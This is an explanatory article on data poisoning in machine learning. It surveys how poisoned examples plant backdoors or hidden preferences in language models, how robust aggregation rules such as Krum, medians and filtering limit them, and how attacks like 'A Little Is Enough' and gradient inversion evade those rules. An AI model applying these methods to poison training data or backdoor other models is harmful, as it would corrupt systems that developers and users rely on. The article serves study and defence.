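# Can data poisoning persist through high-dimensional training and degrade performance?

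## What data poisoning is and how its damage is measured

Data poisoning means putting misleading examples into a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker posts web pages, sends emails or uploads files that a developer later collects, and the damage occurs when the developer trains the model on them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, on software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. In another early attack, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from ordinary mail, which made the filter reject more genuine messages. In 2016 users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft took it down within a day.

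Here, a model is a list of D adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line fitted to a cloud of points has two, a slope and an intercept, while large language models have billions or more. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example. Training computes the gradient of the loss, a vector of D numbers that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how fast it rises. It then moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and repeats. Each training example has its own gradient, and ordinary training averages them, so poisoned examples affect the model by changing that average.

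A training set of N examples contains P poisons and H honest examples, so N = H + P, and the poison rate ε is P/N. An example is honest if the attacker did not choose it, even if it is wrong.

### Ruined models and hidden behaviours

An availability attack is meant to make a model perform badly at its ordinary task. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) reduced a neural network to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of its training data. NIST notes that developers can usually detect availability attacks from the performance metrics they already track, though they may already have paid for the training by then.

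A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to the corner of some training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to give the attackers' label to any image with the patch. What NIST calls targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.

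Backdoors can leave a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs largely unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the capacity of large networks, which can memorise poisoned samples without doing much worse on the rest. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), language models retained a planted command through later training on clean data, but produced it on at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

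Persistence and degradation are separate outcomes. Persistence means that the poison's effect outlasts further training on clean data. Degradation means worse clean performance, measured by accuracy or loss on held-out data with no poison or trigger. A backdoor can persist without degrading the model, while an availability attack can degrade it badly and still lose its effect once the developer resumes training on clean data.

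The two also require different measurements. Measuring persistence requires testing for the planted behaviour before and after the clean training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, using language models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, into the training text, then fine-tuned the models on instructions containing no poison. At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), the smallest model favoured the planted company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model of the same size. After fine-tuning, the gap was 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. For the largest model, the gap fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, about 14% of the original effect.

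The larger models lost more of the poison's effect. Differences of a few points are weak evidence, because each score rests on 20 held-out pairs of completions for each of three company pairs, and the clean models' own scores differ by up to five points. The experiment also measured a preference, so it doesn't show whether the models became worse at anything else.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured degradation and left planted behaviours aside. They trained pairs of language models that shared an architecture, a quantity of text and a training schedule, one model on poisoned text and one on clean. They then compared perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the same clean held-out text:

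$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1.$$

If the clean model scores 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 5%.

### Worse than which model?

Halder and colleagues compare the poisoned model with a clean model of the same size, which isolates the harm that the poison did. A developer deciding how large a model to train may not be able to train that clean model, because nobody knows which examples to remove. For that developer, the useful comparison is with a smaller model trained on the same poisoned data. A third comparison, with a smaller model trained on clean data, matters to a developer who could pay for a vetted dataset but could not then afford the larger model.

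The table gives invented losses on clean test data for four cases. Lower is better.

| Case | Large model, clean data | Large model, poisoned data | Small model, poisoned data | Small model, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| D | 2.00 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

In case A the poison does no general harm, though it may have planted a backdoor that these losses would not reveal. In case B the poison raises the large model's loss by 0.30, but that loss is still lower than either small model's. In case C a developer stuck with the poisoned data should still train the large model, though a small model trained on clean data would have performed better than either poisoned model. Case D is the only one in which the large model performs worse than the small one when both are trained on the poisoned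 data.

"Poison makes large models worse" is therefore true in cases B, C and D if the large model is compared with its clean twin, but only in case D if it is compared with a smaller model with the same poison. Of the three comparisons, doing worse than the smaller poisoned model is the worst result. As long as poison does not improve the small model, a large model that does worse than the poisoned small model would also do worse than the clean one.

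Comparing model sizes on the same data keeps P and H fixed while D changes. But developers usually add data along with parameters, and the result can then depend on whether the attacker poisons a constant share of the data or a constant number of examples.

### One example can steer a plain average

The trouble with averaging is easiest to see in distributed training, a related setting where many machines each compute a gradient and send it to a central server, which averages them. Some machines may be faulty or hostile and send anything, which computer scientists call Byzantine failures. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single hostile machine can set the average to any vector. The machine multiplies the desired average by N, the total number of machines, subtracts the sum of the other machines' gradients, and sends the result.

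Suppose four honest gradients, in one dimension, are 1, 2, 4 and 5, so their average is 3. An attacker who adds a fifth gradient can make the average −10 by sending 5 × (−10) − 12 = −62. The average now has the opposite sign, so the next training step moves the parameter the wrong way.

A poisoner has less freedom than a hostile machine, because the poisoner supplies an example and the training code computes the gradient from it. In linear regression, however, a poisoner can still produce any gradient. The model predicts a label $y$ from a feature vector $x$ as $\theta^T x$, where $\theta$ is the vector of parameters. The loss on one example is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta^T x - y)^2$, and its gradient is $(\theta^T x - y)\,x$. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that submitting the features $x = g$ with the label $y = \theta^T g - 1$ produces any chosen gradient $g$ at any $\theta$,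 because $\theta^T x - y$ then equals 1. This result is known as gradient inversion.

It follows that one poison can make any target vector $\theta$ the minimum of the training loss. The proof takes two lines:

1. Add up the honest examples' gradients at $\theta$, and submit one poison whose gradient there is minus that sum.
2. The total gradient at $\theta$ is now zero, and because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms) a point with zero gradient is a minimum.

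Suppose three clean points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), lie on a line through the origin with slope 2, and the attacker wants a slope of −1. At that slope the clean points' gradients are −3, −12 and −27, which sum to −42, so the poison point's gradient must be +42 to cancel them. The recipe gives the point (42, −43), and least squares on all four points returns a slope of exactly −1.

The attack depends on an absurd data point that many systems would reject. Image pixels, for instance, must fall between 0 and 255. Hoang observes that bounding the allowed features blocks gradient inversion and so blocks the single-poison attack. For linear regression, the labels need a bound as well. If features must stay between −3 and 3 but labels are free, the attacker can submit (3, −17) and still get a slope of −1. If labels must also stay between −6 and 6, the largest gradient one poison can supply at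 the target is 9, well short of the 42 needed. The attacker's best single point is then (3, −6), which drags the slope from 2 down to about 0.43. Five copies of that point would move the slope past −1, so the attack is still possible with bounds but needs more examples.

Hoang also states gradient inversion for logistic regression, where the label is 0 or 1 and the model outputs a probability, but it does not always hold there. For a model with one parameter, set to 1, the gradient is $(\sigma(x) - y)\,x$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. No choice of $x$ and $y$ brings this gradient below about −0.28. A single poison can therefore push the model arbitrarily hard in one direction but only slightly in the other.

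### Rules that limit outliers

The standard remedy is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme gradients. Here are the usual rules, applied to the five gradients −62, 1, 2, 4 and 5.

| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds the gradients and divides by N | −10 |
| Clipped mean | Shrinks any gradient longer than a threshold to the threshold length, then averages; the threshold here is 5 | 1.4 |
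| Geometric median | Picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | For each coordinate, drops the same share of values at the top and at the bottom, then averages the rest; here it drops one at each end | 2.33 |

The honest average was 3. Every robust rule gives a slightly different result, but with the correct sign. If the attacker replaces −62 with −6,200,000, the plain average falls to about −1.24 million and the other results do not change.

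The table uses the trimmed mean from *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which discards values from both ends. Hoang describes another version, which discards the P most extreme values in each coordinate. Here that would remove only −62 and return 3, the honest average.

The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median agree here because in one dimension both are the ordinary median. With more parameters they can differ. For the three vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which would stop training even though every example's vector is nonzero.

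*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between the geometric median and the honest average. If honest gradients outnumber poisoned ones, this distance is at most $2H/(H-P)$ times the honest gradients' average distance from their mean, however extreme the poisoned gradients are. In the five-number example, the bound is 8/3 × 1.5 = 4, and the actual error is 1. The paper's bound for the coordinate-wise median is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not show that the coordinate-wise median actually does 1,000 times worse.

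Some of this theory concerns machines that send malicious gradients, and it applies to poisoned data only under certain conditions. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that poisoned data can steer a shared model as close as desired to any target that a converging gradient attack could reach. The proof assumes convex losses and a system in which each user also learns a personal model. Neural network losses are not convex, so the equivalence needs separate evidence for neural networks.

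A robust rule stops an attacker from dictating the gradient at each training step, but the attacker may still be able to choose where training ends up. Hoang proves that in large enough linear models, an attacker can hold training at any chosen target, even under the clipped mean or the geometric median.

### The question about size

Before that result, Hoang writes, the theoretical case against large models under poisoning rested mostly on a lower bound on the gradient. Poisoners can prevent training from reducing the gradient's length below some constant times $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of parameters. This minimum grows with the size of the model, and a nonzero gradient means that training stopped short of the best parameter values. But Hoang points out that the bound doesn't show whether the poisoned model is worse than one trained with fewer parameters.

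The argument bounds the gradient, which measures slope, but comparing models requires their losses. Near its best setting, a model's loss is roughly $L^* + \|g\|^2/(2k)$, where $L^*$ is the lowest loss that a model of that size can reach, $\|g\|$ is the length of the leftover gradient and $k$ is the curvature of the loss, assumed equal in all directions. If $k$ is 1, a small model with a best loss of 2.50 and a leftover gradient of 0.4 ends at 2.58. A model with four times the parameters has twice the leftover gradient, 0.8, but if its best loss is 2.00, it ends at 2.32, lower than the small model. With sixteen times the parameters, the leftover gradient is 1.6 and adds 1.28 to the loss, so the model would need a best loss below 1.30 to end lower than the small one. The bound on the gradient doesn't give $L^*$ or $k$, so it can't show which model has the lower loss.

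## Whether the unavoidable error in the gradient grows with model size

The case that the unavoidable error in the gradient grows with model size rests on a theorem about averages. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that secure training requires secure averaging, because training repeatedly averages vectors. They then prove a lower bound on the error of any average that includes vectors from an attacker.

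El-Mhamdi and colleagues connect training to averaging through a special case. Suppose each data source holds a vector $x_n$, and its loss is $\|\theta - x_n\|^2$, the squared distance between that vector and the parameters $\theta$. The total loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of the vectors. A training method that resisted poison on every problem would resist it on this one, so it would also be a robust way to average. This argument applies only to methods meant to work on every problem, so predicting the next word might still be easier to secure than averaging arbitrary vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write only that secure training "seems at least as hard" as robust averaging.

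Their sources are users who each supply one vector, but the algebra is the same for single examples. P can therefore count malicious vectors and H honest ones, whether the vectors come from users or from single examples.

### Two datasets that no algorithm can tell apart

Suppose a developer receives eight −1s and two +1s, and knows that an attacker sent two of the ten numbers but not which two. If the attacker sent both +1s, the honest mean is −1. If the attacker sent two of the −1s, the honest numbers are six −1s and two +1s, with a mean of −0.5. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so an algorithm must return the same estimate. The estimate of the honest mean with the smallest worst-case error is −0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 in either case.

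The general proof works the same way. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1, and let Δ be the maximum length of an honest vector.

1. Give the algorithm H copies of $-\Delta u$ and P copies of $+\Delta u$.
2. If the attacker sent the copies of $+\Delta u$, the honest mean is $-\Delta u$.
3. If the attacker sent P of the copies of $-\Delta u$, the honest vectors are the other H − P copies and all P copies of $+\Delta u$. Their mean is $-\Delta u + \frac{2P}{H}\Delta u$.
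4. These two means are $2P\Delta/H$ apart, and no single answer can be closer than half that distance to both. In at least one case, therefore,

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{P}{H}\,\Delta.$$

In step 3 the attacker's vectors are identical to the honest majority's. The attacker's vectors cause an error because a rule that discards outliers would discard an honest minority.

### Where the √D comes from

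The number of parameters, D, does not appear in the proof. It enters the bound through Δ, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume to be about $\sqrt{D}$, the length of a vector with D coordinates that are each about 1 in size. Under this assumption, the error is at least $(P/H)\sqrt{D}$.

The paper's example has one malicious user in a thousand and a model with $10^{12}$ parameters. Honest vectors have length $10^6$, so the error is at least about 1,000 and the squared error, which the paper reports, is at least about $10^6$. The formal theorem gives a looser lower bound of $5 \times 10^5$ on the squared error, or about 700 on the error itself.

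An error of 700 to 1,000 is 0.07% to 0.1% of an honest vector's length, and this percentage is the same for a model of any size. The absolute error grows with the model because the vectors get longer. The error matters more when the honest average is short. In the proof, the average is nearly as long as the individual vectors, so a training step would still go in almost the right direction. Late in training, however, individual gradients can be long while their average is close to zero, because different examples pull the parameters in different directions. If vectors of length $10^6$ had an average of length 100, an error of 1,000 would be ten times as long as the average.

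### The same gap in distributed training

Researchers trying to protect distributed training from hostile machines found the same √D factor. Blanchard and colleagues proposed an aggregation rule called Krum, which scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its N − P − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the gradient with the lowest score. Two hostile machines could defeat a simpler rule that picks the gradient closest to all the others. One would send a distant vector to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send a vector at the shifted centre.

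The guarantee for Krum holds only while the true gradient is longer than $\eta\sqrt{D}\,\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of one coordinate of an honest gradient and η depends on the number of machines. With 100 machines, ten of them hostile, η is about 21. For a model with a million parameters, the true gradient must then be longer than about 21,000σ, and the guarantee no longer applies once training shrinks the gradient below that length. Larger batches help, since averaging $b$ examples divides σ by $\sqrt{b}$, but the batch size would have to grow in proportion to D to cancel the √D.

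*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed how an attacker could exploit this gap. Honest gradients differ a little in every coordinate. With a million coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, two honest gradients typically lie about 1,400 apart. A hostile gradient could match the honest average in every coordinate except one, where it is off by 900. It would lie about 1,350 from a typical honest gradient, closer than honest gradients are to each other, so a rule based on distance could well select it. The paper's defence, Bulyan, uses Krum repeatedly to select N − 2P gradients. In each coordinate, it then averages the N − 4P values closest to the median, which excludes an extreme value in a single coordinate.

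Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, evaded the defenses Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan by making a small change to every coordinate. In their worked example, 24 of 50 machines are hostile, and each sends the honest mean plus 1.75 standard deviations in every coordinate. A few honest values will probably lie further out, so the hostile value becomes the median. No single coordinate looks suspicious, but the total displacement across a million coordinates is 1,750 standard deviations. With 20% of the machines hostile, the attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%. A variant planted backdoors without reducing accuracy.

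Recent work has made the limits of these rules more exact. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, divide a rule's squared error by the honest vectors' average squared distance from their mean, and take the worst case of this ratio. For every rule, the worst case is at least P/(H − P). They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This variant averages several of the gradients with the lowest Krum scores, and practitioners generally prefer it to Krum. For 1,000 vectors, 100 of them malicious, their formulas give these ranges:

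| Rule | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Any rule | At least 0.125 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 900 gradients | Between 0.5 and 2.6 |
| Krum | Between 1.2 and 6.6 |

The denominator of this ratio is the sum of the variances of all D coordinates. If each variance is 1, the denominator is D, so a guarantee stated this way allows the error to grow with √D even if the honest vectors are spread evenly in all directions.

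### Filtering by direction

In 2016, two groups in robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated data, independently published efficient methods of estimating a mean whose error does not grow with √D. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) obtained errors that do not depend on D for several families of data, including the Gaussian, or bell curve. In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) obtained an error that grows with $\sqrt{\log D}$, which is only about 5 for $10^{12}$ parameters.

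Suppose honest vectors have D = 10,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction. They lie about 100 from their mean, in different directions. An attacker with 1% of the data can place every poisoned vector 100 from the mean in the same direction. None is unusually distant, but together they shift the plain average by 1% of 100, which is 1. In general the shift is about ε√D, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can also have errors of that order.

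The poisons are easy to find along the line they share. The honest vectors' variance along it is 1, while the poisons add about 1% of 100², or 100. Filtering uses this difference:

1. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most.
2. If the variance there is no larger than honest data would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight vectors that lie far out in that direction, and start again.

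Some poisons survive the filter, but they can't do much. To shift the average by δ in some direction, a fraction ε of the vectors must lie δ/ε out on average. They therefore add at least $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. Let $\sigma^2$ now be the honest vectors' largest variance in any direction. If the filter keeps going until no direction has a variance above $C\sigma^2$, for some constant C, then

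$$\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon} \le C\sigma^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le \sigma\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

The error bound does not depend on D. Diakonikolas and Kane also show that no algorithm can guarantee an error below order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it assumes only that the variance is bounded. Stronger assumptions allow smaller errors. At a poison rate of 1% and ignoring constants, the limit is 0.1σ for data with bounded variance and 0.01σ for Gaussian data.

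The coordinated shift in *A Little Is Enough* is the kind of pattern that filtering is designed to detect. If the coordinates vary independently, honest gradients have a standard deviation of σ in the direction of the shift, while the hostile ones lie 1.75√D standard deviations from the honest mean.

### Why the lower bound and the filtering guarantee agree

The lower bound, which grows with √D, is consistent with a filtering error that does not depend directly on D. The filtering error depends on σ, and in the proof by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, σ grows with √D because all the honest vectors lie on one line. When P of the honest vectors are at $+\Delta u$ and the rest at $-\Delta u$, their variance along that line is roughly $4\Delta^2 P/H$. In the example with $10^{12}$ parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, σ is about 63,000 and $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,000. The lower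 bound for the same data is 1,000, so the two results agree to within a small constant factor.

This table gives the errors at a poison rate of 0.1%, again ignoring constants. For a given D, honest vectors have the same length in both arrangements.

| Parameters | Length of an honest vector | Smallest possible error if the vectors share one line | Filtering error if they spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
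| $10^4$ | 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| $10^8$ | 10,000 | 10 | 0.03 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Real gradients presumably fall somewhere in between. If the single most variable direction holds a share $s$ of the total variance $D$, then σ is $\sqrt{sD}$ and the filtering error is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon s D}$. With $10^{12}$ parameters and a share of 1%, the error is about 3,200. The error therefore grows with $\sqrt{D}$ even when the honest variation does not all lie on one line, as long as the most variable direction keeps a fixed share of the variance as the model gets larger. The error stays constant only if that share falls in proportion to $1/D$.

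### Which assumption fits real gradients

El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. They consider these conditions unrealistic for large models, for three reasons.

Some users would complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with Roger Federer and others with Serena Williams. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people write Federer and ten write Williams, and the developer knows that ten of the 1,000 are malicious. The ten Williams answers might all be poison, or the malicious users might all have written Federer, in which case about 1% of honest users prefer Williams. As in the proof, the developer can't tell which of these happened.

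The confusion does little harm in this example. A model that gave Williams a probability of 0.5% would be wrong by half a percentage point in either case, and its average loss would rise by no more than about 0.005. Adding parameters would not change that figure. An attacker who put all the poison into one rare question could damage the answer to that question far more, but this would be targeted poisoning, not a general loss of quality.

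Each user also supplies little data. If a user has $m$ examples and each coordinate of the gradient has standard deviation σ, the user's average gradient typically lies $\sigma\sqrt{D/m}$ from its expected value, where $D$ is the number of parameters. For $10^{12}$ parameters and 10,000 examples, that distance is 10,000σ. Having so few examples makes honest users' gradients longer, but it doesn't concentrate their variation along one line. If the noise is independent across coordinates, it spreads over all $D$ directions, and filtering can handle it when there are enough gradients.

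Language gradients are also heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far longer than the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which gradient lengths followed a power law, and suggest this happens because most sentence completions are rare. Heavy tails weaken the filtering guarantee because a few very large honest gradients can raise σ, and a filter may discard them even though they carry information about rare text.

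The evidence about length and disagreement doesn't show how much of the variance lies in the most variable direction, or how that share changes as models grow. The √D lower bound for large language models therefore depends on an assumption that neither kind of evidence tests directly.

Disagreement among honest machines can make robust training fail even in a small model. Suppose the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean is at most $G^2 + B^2\|g\|^2$, where $\|g\|$ is the length of that mean and G and B are constants. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that once the share of hostile machines reaches $1/(2 + B^2)$, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error. This threshold does not depend on the number of parameters, D. It is 50% when B = 0 and about 9% when B = 3.

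### How much data and computing filtering needs

The filtering guarantee also requires a lot of data, roughly D/ε vectors for honest data with bounded variance, according to Diakonikolas and Kane. For a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and 0.1% poison, that is about $10^{15}$ gradients at each step, but a training batch usually contains far fewer examples than the model has parameters.

With so few gradients, even the honest average is imprecise. It typically lies $\sigma\sqrt{D/N}$ from the true mean, where N is the number of gradients averaged. The honest sample also varies more in its most variable direction. For Gaussian noise, its standard deviation there is roughly $(1 + \sqrt{D/N})\,\sigma$, so poison that survives filtering can move the average by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \sqrt{D/N})\,\sigma$. At a poison rate of 1%, that gives:

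| Parameters per gradient (D/N) | Sampling error without poison | Further error that poison can cause after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1σ | 0.11σ |
| 1 | 1σ | 0.2σ |
| 100 | 10σ | 1.1σ |

When the noise spreads evenly, the effect of model size on the error from poison depends on the amount of data. With far more examples than parameters (the ample-data regime), making the model larger hardly changes this error. When parameters and examples grow together (the proportional regime), it stays constant. If the model grows while the data stay fixed, it rises roughly with √D. In the last two rows of the table, the error from poison is smaller than the sampling error, but sampling errors partly cancel because their directions vary from batch to batch, while an attacker can push the gradient in the same direction every time.

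Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, found that the error in the final parameters depends on the amount of data in a similar way. With $D$ parameters, $N$ training examples and $q$ hostile machines, their method's error is of order $\sqrt{Dq/N}$, compared with $\sqrt{D/N}$ when no machine is hostile. For a million parameters, 100 million examples and nine hostile machines, these expressions equal 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying the data by 100 would cut both to a tenth.

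Computing time was another obstacle. Lai and colleagues ran their method on 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reached hundreds of dimensions, but neural networks have far more. For N gradients with D parameters each, aggregators whose error is nearly independent of dimension used to need time proportional to at least ND². *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) introduced the first such aggregator that takes time roughly proportional to ND. For 1,000 gradients and a billion parameters, this reduces the number of operations from about $10^{21}$ to about $10^{12}$, before constants and logarithmic factors.

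*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) examined whether any attack could cause as much error as the √ε bound allows. It presented HiDRA, the first effective attack on aggregators with dimension-free guarantees.

### From leftover gradient to loss

Training with a robust aggregation rule stops when the aggregated gradient reaches zero. The honest gradient $g$ then has the same length as the aggregation error. As before, this remaining gradient adds $\|g\|^2/(2k)$ to the loss if the curvature $k$ is the same in every direction.

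The length of a gradient means little until it is compared with the curvature. In linear regression, an example's gradient is its prediction error times its feature vector. With D features of size about 1, the gradient's length grows with √D. Dividing every feature by √D and multiplying every parameter by √D leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it shortens every gradient by a factor of √D and reduces the curvature by a factor of D. The two changes cancel in $\|g\|^2/(2k)$. A gradient bound that grows with √D may therefore reflect only the developer's choice of units for the features.

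Curvature also varies by direction. A leftover gradient of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss in a direction with curvature 1, but 0.5 in a direction with curvature 0.01. If a large network has many nearly flat directions, a small leftover gradient does not guarantee a low loss.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) turned filtering into a training method with a guarantee on the loss. Sever trains the model as usual, computes each example's gradient at the fitted parameters and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It removes some of the examples furthest out along that direction, retrains, and repeats until it finds nothing more to remove. With enough data and bounded variance, the leftover gradient is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the curvature is at least $k$ in every direction, the extra loss is of order $\varepsilon\sigma^2/k$. Neither expression contains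 D. For non-convex losses, as in neural networks, only the guarantee on the gradient remains.

In practice, Sever reduced the damage without eliminating it. With 1% poison in a dataset of emails, it misclassified 7.4% of test messages, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences and 3% without poison. On a drug-design task with 10% poison, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for other defences and 1.23 without poison.

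A larger model ends up worse only if poisoning adds more loss than the additional parameters remove. Suppose a model with 100 parameters has a best possible loss of 2.50, and one with 40,000 has a best possible loss of 2.00. The poison rate is 1%, data are ample, and the curvature and the honest variance are 1 in every direction. Under a rule with an error of ε√D, such as the geometric median in its bad cases, the leftover gradients are 0.1 and 2. The small model ends with a loss of 2.505 and the large one with 4.00, so the large model is much worse. Under filtering, both leftover gradients are about 0.1, ignoring constants, and the losses are 2.505 and 2.005, so the large model is still clearly better.

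## A theorem on steering large linear models to any target

Hoang proved that an attacker can hold a large linear model at any chosen target even under two common robust aggregation rules, which limit what the attacker can do to each gradient. A suitable set of poisons makes the target a stationary point, where the training rule no longer changes the parameters. Hoang calls this arbitrary model manipulation.

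The theorem covers linear and logistic regression with one parameter per feature. Training uses gradient descent, with the geometric median or the clipped mean in place of the plain average, and the clipping threshold Δ can take any value. There are four conditions:

- The honest feature vectors are independent and isotropic, meaning that rotating their distribution leaves it unchanged.
- The model has at least 1,024 parameters.
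- $H \ge 6272\,D\ln D$, so honest examples far outnumber parameters.
- $D \ge 169\,H^2/P^2$.

For any fixed target, the probability that some set of P poisons makes it stationary is then at least $1 - 2/D$. With a million parameters, this bound is 99.9998%. It holds whether the honest labels follow a true linear model exactly, contain noise, or come from coin flips.

The last condition is equivalent to $P/H \ge 13/\sqrt{D}$. The attacker needs 13 poisons per 100 honest examples if the model has 10,000 parameters, but only 1.3 if it has a million.

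### Why honest examples lose their pull

Clipping limits each gradient to length Δ, so the poisons can move the average gradient by at most $P\Delta/N$, whatever the dimension. Larger models are easier to attack because the honest examples counteract the poisons less.

In a linear model, an example's gradient lies along its feature vector, and the label affects only the gradient's length and sign. A random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including that of the true model. Ignoring sign, the component of a random unit vector along a given direction averages 0.5 in three dimensions and 0.0008 in a million. Most of each honest gradient is therefore perpendicular to the true model's direction, and these perpendicular parts cancel when training combines many examples. Hoang shows that the expected clipped honest gradient has length at most $12\Delta/\sqrt{D}$.

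The attacker can make every poisoned example push in the same direction, so their effects don't cancel. With one poisoned example per 100 clean ones, their combined push is about 0.01Δ. The clean examples' pull is at most 0.12Δ with 10,000 parameters, 0.012Δ with a million and 0.0012Δ with 100 million.

### The proof in four steps

1. **Find what the poisons must cancel.** Under the clipped mean, the target is stationary if all the clipped gradients there sum to zero. The poisons can arrange this if the honest ones sum to a vector no longer than PΔ, because each poison can then supply an equal share of the opposite vector. For the geometric median, replace each honest gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction. If these sum to a vector no longer than P, then P poisons with zero gradient hold the median at zero. Moving the median a small distance away from zero would add that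 distance P times over, and the savings on the honest gradients could not make up for it.
2. **Bound the expected honest pull.** The unit vectors' expected value has length at most $12/\sqrt{D}$, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one.
3. **Allow for chance.** A finite set of random vectors does not cancel perfectly. With probability at least $1-2/D$, the honest sum lies within $56\sqrt{2H\ln D}$ of its expected value.
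4. **Add the two bounds.** The honest sum has length at most

$$\frac{12H}{\sqrt{D}} + 56\sqrt{2H\ln D} \;\le\; \frac{13H}{\sqrt{D}} \;\le\; P.$$

The condition on H makes the chance term no larger than $H/\sqrt{D}$, which gives the first inequality. The second inequality restates the condition $D \ge 169H^2/P^2$, since $169 = 13^2$. For the clipped mean, every term is multiplied by Δ.

### How large the model and the dataset must be

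With 100 honest examples per poison, the theorem applies to models with at least about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if their training involves web data. But at that size, the condition on H requires about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ honest examples, so the attacker must supply 1.5 billion poisons.

For smaller datasets, Hoang gives a variant in which the attacker needs $P \ge 728\sqrt{H\ln D}$, but the last step of the proof yields a constant of $728\sqrt{2}$, or about 1,030. With the larger constant, a trillion parameters and a trillion honest examples, the attacker would need 5.4 billion poisons, or 0.54% of the honest total. With a million honest examples, the attacker would need more than five million poisons, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who controls a minority of the data.

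These constants are very loose. The average component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction is about $0.8/\sqrt{D}$, a fifteenth of Hoang's bound. The squared length of the honest sum in step 1 therefore averages at most about $H + 0.64H^2/D$, so the attacker needs only about

$$P \ge \sqrt{H + \frac{0.64\,H^2}{D}}.$$

By this estimate, 10,000 poisons among a million honest examples can make any target stationary in a model with about 6,400 parameters. If parameters far outnumber examples, about $\sqrt{H}$ poisons are enough, or 1,000 for a million honest examples. A hundredfold increase in honest data then requires only ten times as many poisons.

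| Parameters | Poisons per honest example, by the theorem | Honest examples the theorem requires | Poisons per honest example, by the direct estimate with ample data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 13% | $5.8 \times 10^8$ | 0.8% |
| $10^6$ | 1.3% | $8.7 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.08% |
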